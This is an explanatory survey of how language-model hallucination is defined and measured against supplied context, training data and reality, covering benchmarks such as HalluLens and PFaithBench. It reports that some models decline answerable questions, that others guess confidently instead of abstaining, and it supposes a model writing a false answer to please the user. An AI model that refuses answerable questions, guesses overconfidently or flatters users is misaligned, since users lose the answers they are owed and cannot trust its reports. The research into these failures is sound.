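# Faithful to what? Context, training data and reality as standards for judging whether model statements are true

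## Three standards for judging one answer

People check a language model's answer against the text that came with the question, the text the model learned from, or the world. Usually the choice makes no difference. If someone gives a model an encyclopedia article on France and asks for the capital, "Paris" is correct by all three standards. But an answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another when the document is wrong or old, when the question is about a story, or when the training text contains a mistake. Two researchers who both report how often a model "hallucinates" may therefore be counting different things.

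### Where a model's answers come from

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Most of the learning happens in pretraining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its *Glossary* that the model learns at this stage to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, using a vast unlabeled collection of text. This collection makes up most of the model's training data. Its sentences aren't marked as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, treats this as one cause of factual error. Developers then train the model further, partly on human rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions.

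A model that has learned to predict text can also recite facts, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes as an unintended side effect. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can state from its weights alone. Its context is everything it receives along with the question, such as a document, search results or the earlier conversation. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes the two by when the model gets the information, with parametric knowledge coming from pretraining and contextual knowledge from what the model sees while it is answering. Contexts have become very long, and according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the current Claude models accept a million tokens (word fragments), or several hundred thousand English words. The user doesn't always choose the context. In retrieval-augmented generation,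 a search engine fetches passages and places them in the context before the model answers, and the user may never read them.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so the model may not know about later events unless the context supplies them. The date is imprecise. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025, while the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same model a "reliable" cutoff of February 2025, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Models are also unreliable when reporting their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the developer's date for Claude 3 Opus as August 2023 and the model's own answer as 2021; the benchmark's measurements put boundaries in April and August 2023. Cheng, Marone and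 Weller (2024) found in *Dated Data* that the effective cutoff can also differ from one part of the training data to another, partly because new web crawls contain a good deal of old text.

### One question and three answers

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) illustrate the possible verdicts in their hallucination benchmark, *HalluLens*, with questions about the Olympic Games. Their examples can be combined into one case. Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The question comes with a document in which the most recent Games took place on Mars in 2024. The model's training data end in September 2023, when the most recent Games were the ones held in Tokyo in 2021. In reality, the latest Games took place in Paris in 2024.

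Each of the three places is the right answer by a different standard. A standard is whatever we compare a claim with to judge whether it is true. Context-faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. Training-data consistency is agreement with the text the model learned from. Factuality is agreement with the world, which in practice means agreement with some trusted record of it.

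| Answer | Context-faithfulness | Training-data consistency | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | passes | fails | fails |
| Tokyo | fails | passes | fails |
| Paris | fails | fails | passes |

In the middle column, Paris is judged against training text from before September 2023, in which the Tokyo Games are the latest to have taken place. That text contains plenty about Paris as the host of the coming Games, so a model could work out from the date of the question that those Games must be over, but it would be inferring this from a schedule.

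"Cape Town", which Bang and colleagues use as an example of invention, fails all three tests, since Cape Town has never hosted the Summer Games. "I don't know" makes no claim about the location, so it neither passes nor fails. Researchers call this abstention and usually score it separately. The three-way split also depends on the model's old cutoff. Training data up to June 2026 includes the Paris Games, so for a model trained on it, only the document disagrees with the other two standards.

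The wording of a question can settle which standard applies. In Bang and colleagues' version of the Mars example, the user asks where the Games took place "according to the doc", so they count "Paris" as a hallucination even though it may be true. Without that phrase, the question doesn't specify a standard. Most people who ask it want "Paris", but someone testing whether a model can read a satirical article wants "Mars". Users are unlikely to want "Tokyo", but the training-data column helps developers distinguish a model that faithfully reproduces old information from one that makes things up. The first model needs newer information, and the second needs training on when to abstain.

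### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

In computing, "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to computer vision, where it described programs that add plausible detail to an image, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Translation researchers used it for a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to fluent translations "completely untethered from the source material", whether or not they happened to be true.

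Research on summarization still judged output against the source document, but it counted more things as hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. Most questions to a chatbot come with no document, so the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In a closed-domain hallucination, a model told to use only the given context makes up something extra. In an open-domain hallucination, it confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input. By 2025 OpenAI was defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", with no mention of a source document.

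The survey by Ji and colleagues shows this change in progress. They generally define hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source it was supposed to follow, but they observe that work on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source. If world knowledge counts as a source, almost any false statement is unfaithful to it. Other work used the training data as the reference. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) defines a hallucination as fabricated text with no grounding in the training data. By this definition, a model that repeats the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains makes an error but does not hallucinate, because the myth is common in the training text.

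Each answer to the Olympics question is a hallucination under two of the three definitions. A summarization researcher would call "Tokyo" and "Paris" hallucinations. OpenAI's 2025 definition covers "Mars" and "Tokyo", and the training-data definition covers "Mars" and "Paris". *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) reviews the competing classifications and concludes that the field still lacks a clear, measurable definition, which makes detection hard to put into practice. The safest general use of "hallucination" is for a claim that fails a chosen standard, with the standard stated.

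### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers in the source-based tradition commonly distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a news article which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary which adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article mentions that such trials have started but doesn't mention China. The addition may well be correct. Ji and colleagues note that true additions can make a summary more informative, though most of the literature treats them with caution because a reader cannot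 verify them from the source.

Measured against the Mars document, "Tokyo" and "Paris" are both intrinsic hallucinations. If the model had added that the Games lasted 17 days, that would be extrinsic, assuming the document gives no dates.

Later authors redefined "extrinsic", so its meaning varies across recent papers. Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data, and they extend "intrinsic" to cover content that the input neither supports nor contradicts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the old and new senses, defining extrinsic output as both inconsistent with the training data and impossible to check from the input. Its example is again the claim about Chinese vaccine trials, which meets only the second condition. The claim can't be checked from the article, but it is consistent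 with the training data, because China did run such trials and any recent model's training data covers them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use different wording again, saying that extrinsic hallucinations "contradict the training data or external reality".

These differences lead to different verdicts on the same answer. If the model with the 2023 cutoff answers "Tokyo" with no document in its context, Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. Under the wording of Kalai and colleagues, it is an extrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts external reality. The older definition requires a source text, so it does not apply here. The "or" in Kalai and colleagues' definition causes no problem within their mathematical argument, because they assume training data without errors, and a false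 statement cannot be grounded in entirely correct data. Real training data contain errors and go out of date, so outside the proof it matters which half of the definition one applies.

### A general scheme

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to unify all these usages. They argue that every definition of hallucination already contains three choices: what counts as the truth, what the model gets to see, and how to resolve conflicts. They think most disputes arise because authors leave these choices unstated, so their scheme makes them explicit in five steps.

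Let x be the input to the model and y its output. The evaluator first extracts C(y), the set of atomic claims in y, where each atomic claim is a single checkable assertion that a user can see. Extraction must preserve the level of certainty expressed in the output, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. The scheme covers the second only if the model states it in a form that could turn out wrong, such as "X is 70% likely".

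Next the evaluator fixes a reference world W, which Liu and colleagues write as a triple (S, H, R). S is a set of possible states of the world. H is a set of possible interaction histories, such as instructions, dialogue or logs. R is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history are allowed. W can be a single news article, a database, a computer program or the position on a chessboard.

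The view function V then picks out a part of that world, V(W, x) ⊆ S × H. Formally this is the part relevant to the input; in their examples Liu and colleagues use it for what the model can observe. A conflict policy P specifies how to reconcile sources that disagree, for example "the knowledge base overrides the text in the context". Finally a truth function T, which depends on W and P, assigns each claim c one of three values:

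T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The output y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

One of their examples is an article about a company whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly, then adds that the company exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised the strong performance. With the article as W, the revenue claim is true and the other two are false. Either false claim alone would make the summary a hallucination. In another example, which has no document, someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami. Here W is the public record and the winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model had no access to W while writing it.

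The same procedure reproduces the Olympics table. Each answer contains one claim, that the latest Summer Games took place in the named city or on the named planet.

| Reference world W | Visible to the model (V) | Conflict policy P | Mars | Tokyo | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document | The document | The document is the only authority | true | false | false |
| Training data to September 2023 | The document, plus memory | Training data override the document | false | true | false |
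| Record of the Games in December 2026 | The document, plus memory | The record overrides document and memory | false | false | true |

The middle row depends on treating the training data as a description of the present. If the rules in R treat the data as a description of the world in September 2023 and no later, the data don't determine which Games are the latest in December 2026, and both "Tokyo" and "Paris" count as unknown.

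The conflict policy matters most when W contains several sources. Suppose W consists of the document and the public record of the Games. If the document takes precedence, "Mars" is true and "Paris" is false. These verdicts reverse if the record takes precedence, even though W, V and the model's answer stay the same.

Claim extraction can also affect the result. A careful model might reply that the document says the Games took place on Mars, but that they really took place in Paris. If the evaluator keeps the attribution, both the claim about the document and the claim about Paris are true under the factual standard. If the evaluator drops it and extracts "the Games took place on Mars", it will label a good answer a hallucination.

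The scheme does not fit the older usages as well as its title suggests. Under it, a claim is a hallucination only if its value is "false". An extrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' sense, such as the 17 days, is "unknown" against the Mars document, so it does not count, although summarization researchers have always counted such additions. An evaluator can still count them as hallucinations by adding a rule to R that the document is complete and anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues describe the source article as complete in their earnings example but do not make this a general rule.

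The definition also conflicts somewhat with its stated purpose. They want "hallucination" to cover only errors in a model's internal picture of the world, not errors that occur because training has taught the model to sound confident however uncertain it is. But the test depends only on the output. If a model has the right information internally and still writes "Mars" to please the user, its claim is false under the factual standard, so it counts as a hallucination under the formal definition.

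One practical advantage of the scheme is that a program can compute T exactly in artificial worlds. In chess, W is the position and the rules, so the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move is false if a pawn stands in the way, and no human grader has to decide. Liu, Gangal and several of their co-authors used this principle to build *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that varies one component while keeping the others fixed. They tested a dozen models and found that the strongest ones almost always report correctly what they observe directly, but still make errors about what they saw earlier and what an action will cause. Models also relied on testimony within the environment over their own direct observation, which is relevant to the Mars document because it is also testimony.

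### Objections to the scheme

Liu and colleagues discuss three reasons to doubt that a unified definition is worth having. Some researchers think that hallucination is fundamentally a problem of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues support this view theoretically by showing that pretraining leads to errors on arbitrary facts even when the training data are flawless. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that the errors persist because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of the questions and got 24 per cent right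 and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent and got nearly as many right, 22 per cent, but its errors were almost two thirds lower, at 26 per cent.

Liu and colleagues accept that abstention reduces hallucination, but they deny that it repairs the model's underlying picture of the world. In their example, a software agent has to submit a web form, but its internal representation of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will abstain, and the form will remain unsubmitted. The Olympics case suggests a further reply, which is that calibration is always relative to some standard. The 75 per cent of wrong answers are wrong relative to an answer key that somebody had to choose. A model whose training data consistently name Tokyo may be very confident in "Tokyo", and we cannot judge whether that confidence is misplaced until we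 decide what the answer should agree with.

Other researchers expect models to stop inventing answers once retrieval gives them the right sources. In the scheme's terms, retrieval enlarges V, and Liu and colleagues agree that this helps a great deal when the answer is a single fact in an external document. But the model may still misread the document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and its memory. Retrieval also does little for questions that no document answers, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The Mars document is a difficult case for the view that retrieval is enough, because a retrieval system could have supplied it.

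The most practical objection is that each task needs its own engineering anyway. Summarization has faithfulness metrics, factual question answering has knowledge bases, and agents have programs that check whether an action is valid. All of these improved without an agreed definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a common description explains when a remedy for one task will work for another. Retrieval helps with factual questions, where W consists of external documents, but barely helps with code execution, where W is the state of a running program. The description also explains why a model can improve on a test of faithful summaries and get worse on a test of factual accuracy, since the two tests use different reference worlds. This account of known results is plausible, but the position paper reports no experiment that used the scheme to predict a failure in advance. The scheme is more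 clearly useful for interpreting other people's results, because an evaluator who has to write down W, V and P when reporting a hallucination rate also shows which answers would have passed.

The scheme does not choose W and P, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Open questions about the world have no single complete reference world, so in practice W must be bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that the evaluator then judges consistency with a stated reference rather than absolute truth. They also concede that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree, and they do not claim that every task has one correct order of precedence. For the Olympics question, the scheme yields a different correct answer for each setting and gives no grounds for preferring one setting to another. Those grounds have to come from elsewhere, above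 all from what the asker wanted to know.

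## Judging an answer against the text the model was given

Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, including any mistakes. Context-faithfulness is the obvious standard for such a request, and an evaluator can apply it with only the answer and the supplied text. The evaluator splits the answer into claims and finds the relevant part of the text for each one. They then decide whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and combine the verdicts.

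### From answer to verdict

Many sentences can't be checked without their context. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) describe a chat in which a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Before checking the reply, the evaluator has to fill in who "he" is and what event the age refers to. The reply passes their test if an ordinary reader would agree with a sentence that begins "According to the source" and continues with the completed claim. It passes when the source says that Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968, even though the reader has to calculate his age from the dates.

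Programs usually split the answer into claims, and their mistakes affect the result. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents a checker called HallDetect and acknowledges that the models it uses to extract claims may omit or distort them. An answer can therefore pass because the extractor omitted its only false claim.

A checker can read all of a short document but may have to retrieve the relevant sentences from a long one, and it can miss a sentence that changes their meaning. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, take an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, in which a boy cuts down a tree's trunk to make a boat. The sentence saying that the tree was happy is followed by "But not really." A checker that retrieves only the first sentence will accept the claim that the tree was happy.

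It can be hard to judge whether an unsupported statement contradicts the source or only adds to it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss a golf report in which Camilo Villegas hit two of the day's five holes-in-one, and the total of five equalled a record from 2002. A model's summary credits Villegas with two holes-in-one, "tying the record", but the record was for the day's total. The report doesn't rule out that two by one player also equalled some record, so Ding and colleagues label the sentence fabricated and not contradictory. They do find a contradiction in a summary that describes a coming fight as Conor McGregor's eighth title defence, because according to the article his opponent holds the title.

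Evaluators combine the verdicts in different ways. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, while other evaluators report the share of claims that the text supports. A simple count treats all errors as equally bad. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, points out that in a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting is far more serious than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide an error. Reiter cites a basketball report that said Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Both figures are right, but together they suggest that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he was on the other team.

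### How a program recognises entailment

When a claim follows from a text, researchers call the relation textual entailment. By the most widely cited definition, which Korman and colleagues attribute to Ido Dagan and collaborators, a text entails a claim if a person reading it would typically infer that the claim is most probably true. This is looser than logical implication. Readers infer from "most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

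Korman and colleagues show that the definition excludes some claims the text supports and includes others it doesn't. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath would not normally infer that Charles has no pathological fear of bathing, because the thought would never occur to them, yet the text clearly supports it. Someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets will infer that he most probably lost, yet the text leaves open who won. Their own definition therefore requires that a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself, whether or not the reader actually does so. The raffle case matters for checking summaries because "John lost the raffle" would almost always be true but have no support in the text.

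An entailment classifier is usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where "neutral" means that the first text neither supports nor contradicts the second. Given a new pair, it produces a score for each label. Such classifiers need little computing power, and HallDetect's uses less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. But they don't always work well on new kinds of text, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that researchers who first applied standard entailment data to summaries got poor results.

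A judge model does the same job from written instructions. The evaluator puts the source, the claim and the question into a prompt, and a general-purpose model writes the verdict. On VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 summary sentences built by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5 per cent as a judge. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful sentences, so guessing scores 50. The best model trained for checking, Lynx 70B, scored 66.1, but DeepSeek-V3 scored only 60.4 as a judge, so prompting a large model does not guarantee a good checker. GPT-5 still missed 29 per cent of the unfaithful sentences. Its score may also be slightly inflated, because GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreement with a human label sent that label back for review. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that judges agree much better with people if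 they are first given a few human-labelled answers about the same source.

Both kinds of checker draw on outside knowledge when they are supposed to rely only on the text. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested this by replacing each text with a random one from which the claim no longer followed. The models were more likely to wrongly report that the claim followed from the text when they treated it as a known fact. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found a related bias in newer judge models, which often disregard a supplied answer key that conflicts with their memory.

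### Why truth plays no part

That bias is a fault because the standard gives the checker no reason to consider whether the answer is true in reality. FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models in which people marked the hallucinations, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats the error counts as faithful, while one that calls water odorless counts as a hallucination.

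We can check whether an answer follows from a text without judging whether either is true. Korman and colleagues note that we can infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of green cheese" without believing either sentence. FaithBench does consider truth when it grades how serious a hallucination is. Its "benign" label covers additions that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports and that a reader would find acceptable, though it still counts them as hallucinations.

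### The background-knowledge problem

Almost every inference from a text uses knowledge that the text leaves out. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes follows by addition, but only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Checkers who may use no outside knowledge will reject claims that any reader would accept, but if they may use all of it, every true statement passes and the check becomes a test of factuality.

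Ding and colleagues try to mark the boundary by giving the disputed cases a separate label. Let D be the document together with knowledge of the language, E be knowledge about the world, and s be a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | Villegas hit two holes-in-one |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-s | It is McGregor's eighth title defence |
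| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | Jack Nicklaus has won the Masters six times |
| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor not-s, and D and E together do not imply s | Villegas tied the record |

The Nicklaus sentence summarizes an article that mentions he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters Tournament receives a green jacket and will consider the sentence fully supported. Readers who don't know this will think the model added it.

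Such cases make up about 9 per cent of the sentences in VeriGray, which is enough to change a model's score. For GPT-5, 6 per cent of sentences were unfaithful and another 16 per cent were either Out-Dependent or ambiguously worded. A lenient evaluator would therefore report an error rate of 6 per cent and a strict one 22 per cent for the same summaries. Human annotators are also inconsistent about which of these cases they count as errors. In FaithBench, all of them accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage stated only that it was the prize's 46th year.

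The scheme assumes, as Ding and colleagues state, that D and E do not contradict each other. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. So if the document places the latest Olympics on Mars and E places them in Paris, an invented claim about the length of the Games follows from D and E together and is labelled Out-Dependent instead of fabricated. The label works for accurate documents but needs a further rule for false ones.

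A reader's comment under Reiter's post shows that the verdict on a summary can depend on knowledge missing from the source text. Suppose a patient's record lists type 1 diabetes, and a model's summary describes the patient as dependent on insulin. The commenter does not consider this a hallucination, since people with type 1 diabetes need insulin. If the record lists type 2 diabetes, the same summary is a hallucination unless the record also mentions insulin dependence, because many people with type 2 manage without insulin. The same applies to type 5, but a checker may lack the knowledge to judge that case. Type 5 is rare in developed countries and, according to the commenter, entered the classification only in 2025, so an earlier model's training data may not cover it.

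The three records differ by one numeral, and a reader needs medical knowledge to see why the verdict changes. Even the easy case, the type 1 summary, is open to dispute. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, it is Out-Dependent if the need for insulin is a fact about the disease, but supported if that need is part of what "type 1 diabetes" means. Either reading is defensible, because doctors used to call type 1 "insulin-dependent diabetes".

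Korman and colleagues offer the most useful solution by defining entailment relative to a group of readers. For New Zealanders, who know the city, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand, but for most other people it does not. On this view, the type 1 summary is faithful for clinicians and may not be for patients. An evaluator who names the intended readers can at least apply one rule consistently. Some inferences will still be provisional. The commenter lists "the patient has a left and a right arm" among the things we take for granted, but a line about an amputation would cancel that inference.

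### When the text is silent

The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separates claims that contradict the text from claims the text doesn't address, but many checkers merge the two. The judge prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) assigns a score of 0 to facts that are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable", so the score alone doesn't show which problem to fix.

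A context-faithful model should abstain when the text doesn't contain the answer to a question. Earlier benchmarks such as FaithEval include unanswerable questions but generally compare them with different, answerable ones. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced PFaithBench, which keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. Each of its 3,344 examples pairs a context that contains the answer with a near-copy that lacks a key piece of evidence. Models are instructed to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" if it is insufficient.

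A judge model labels each reply correct (C), wrong (W) or "I don't know" (IDK). Let y⁺ be the reply given the sufficient context and y⁻ the reply given the insufficient one. The percentages below are for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that can answer directly or reason step by step first.

| Measure | Definition | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(y⁻ is C or W) | 27.9 | 56.6 |
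| Over-abstention | P(y⁺ is IDK) | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Answer accuracy | P(y⁺ is C) | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| Decision faithfulness accuracy | P(y⁺ is C or W, and y⁻ is IDK) | 66.3 | 41.7 |
| Strict faithfulness accuracy | P(y⁺ is C, and y⁻ is IDK) | 55.2 | 33.8 |

The reasoning mode would score slightly better on a test that used only sufficient contexts. The paired test shows that in this mode the model also answers more than half of the questions it should decline. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve Qwen models both with and without reasoning, and ten of them over-answered more with reasoning.

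Zhang and colleagues ran 39 tests, counting the two modes separately, and report that over-answering clearly outweighed over-abstention in 35 of them. Olmo-3-7B was an exception and declined 48 per cent of the questions it could have answered. The highest strict accuracy was 64.4 per cent, from Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning. All the models have open weights and at most about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. The researchers suggest that training which rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a mistake encourages models to guess, but they did not test this explanation.

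A correct answer can also be an error on this benchmark. If someone deletes the host city from an article on the 2024 Olympics and the model still answers "Paris", it has over-answered. Zhang and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage, measure it as P(y⁻ is C), and find that it mostly grows with model size within a family. The measure probably includes some lucky guesses, since a question that compares two people or places has few possible answers.

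Models can learn to decline when the text doesn't contain the answer, but they also learn shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, and its strict accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose from 30 to 61 per cent. When they then took the sufficient contexts from one dataset and the insufficient ones from another, the model apparently learned to recognise the dataset. It answered 63 per cent of the unanswerable questions of one type and declined 62 per cent of the answerable questions of the other.

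### Where the standard fits

For private documents, context-faithfulness is often the only standard available. No public record or training set contains what a patient told a doctor this morning, so a summary of the conversation can only be checked against the transcript. A hospital can run a checker as small as HallDetect on its own computer without sending the transcript to anyone. Context-faithfulness also suits summaries of public documents, because their readers want to know what the document contains.

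But an answer that repeats an error in the source still passes the check. A perfect score for the Mars answer means only that the model read the document correctly. The standard even penalises a model that silently corrects a wrong date, although the correction may help the reader. Rashkin and colleagues accept this limit, treating the source as given and leaving its quality to separate measures. This works when the user has chosen the document and knows how far to trust it. But when a search engine has chosen it, the user may never have seen the page and may mistake a faithful answer for a true one.

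## Judging an answer against the model's training data

When a question comes without a document to check the answer against, *HalluLens* (Bang et al., April 2025) uses the model's training data. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the claim is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and it treats factuality separately.

### Why separate hallucination from factuality?

Bang and colleagues' main reason is that judging factuality requires an oracle, an authority outside the model that settles what is true, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. A model's training data and input are fixed, so we can define consistency with them without settling any dispute about the world. They accept that a controversial statement is therefore not a hallucination if the training data contain evidence for it.

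They also think a model should not be blamed when the world changes after its training cutoff, so they excuse "Tokyo" in the Olympics example. They add that the two faults need different remedies.

The training cutoff explains the error but does not fully excuse it. A model given the current date can calculate that its information is three years old and include that in its answer. If it answers "Tokyo" without this warning, the answer is consistent with its training data but still overconfident.

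### Three tests based on Wikipedia

Few developers disclose their training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have learned from it. Their benchmark has three new tests, and a program writes fresh questions for each evaluation so that models can't easily score well by memorizing leaked answers.

PreciseWikiQA contains 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes each question from one section of a Wikipedia page, then writes the answer key from the same section. The researchers checked a sample of the keys and found that 97.2 per cent were correct. The questions cover ten levels of difficulty, based on how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough measure of how often the training data mention its subject. Because the answer should be in the training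 data, a refusal counts as a mistake.

LongWiki contains 250 questions that each need an answer of at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A program splits each answer into claims and compares them with passages from Wikipedia. It does not search the web because it might find information newer than the model's training data.

NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that don't exist. They cover 8,000 names of species and medicines, made by mixing parts of real names, and 1,950 invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. No training data describe these things, so any description of them is a hallucination.

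The table gives results in per cent for five of the 13 models tested. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Model | PreciseWikiQA: refused | PreciseWikiQA: wrong when it answered | PreciseWikiQA: correct overall | LongWiki: precision | NonExistentRefusal: accepted invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
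| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 40.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, but it also described many things that don't exist. Llama-3.1-405B declined more than half of the answerable questions and was wrong least often when it did answer. Which model hallucinates less therefore depends partly on whether we count errors among all questions or only among those a model attempts.

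These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models, many of them newer, on 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent. The small model GPT-5-nano did best, ahead of the full GPT-5, which suggests that recognising an unfamiliar name does not require extensive knowledge.

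The tests from *HalluLens* fit the definition only loosely. If a model learned a wrong date from some other website, the training data supports its answer, but PreciseWikiQA marks the answer as a hallucination because Wikipedia gives a different date. Wikipedia is also a common answer key for tests of factuality. Bang and colleagues found that SimpleQA, which draws about 80 per cent of its questions from Wikipedia, ranks models similarly. The separation does affect which questions qualify, since *HalluLens* excludes benchmarks such as FreshQA, which ask about events after the cutoff.

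### Stored facts and recalled facts

A model may get a fact from its training data wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but can't produce it when asked. An ordinary test records a wrong answer in both cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tried to distinguish the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To find out whether a model has stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, the researchers supply the article's text up to the word "Boardwalk" and have the model complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If the model succeeds in most of its eight attempts at either task, they count the fact as encoded. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band played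 its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Obscure facts were harder to recall even when they were encoded. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63 per cent of the encoded obscure facts, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones.

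Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't generate. In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but that the models couldn't recall directly. It helped much less with facts that the first test had not found.

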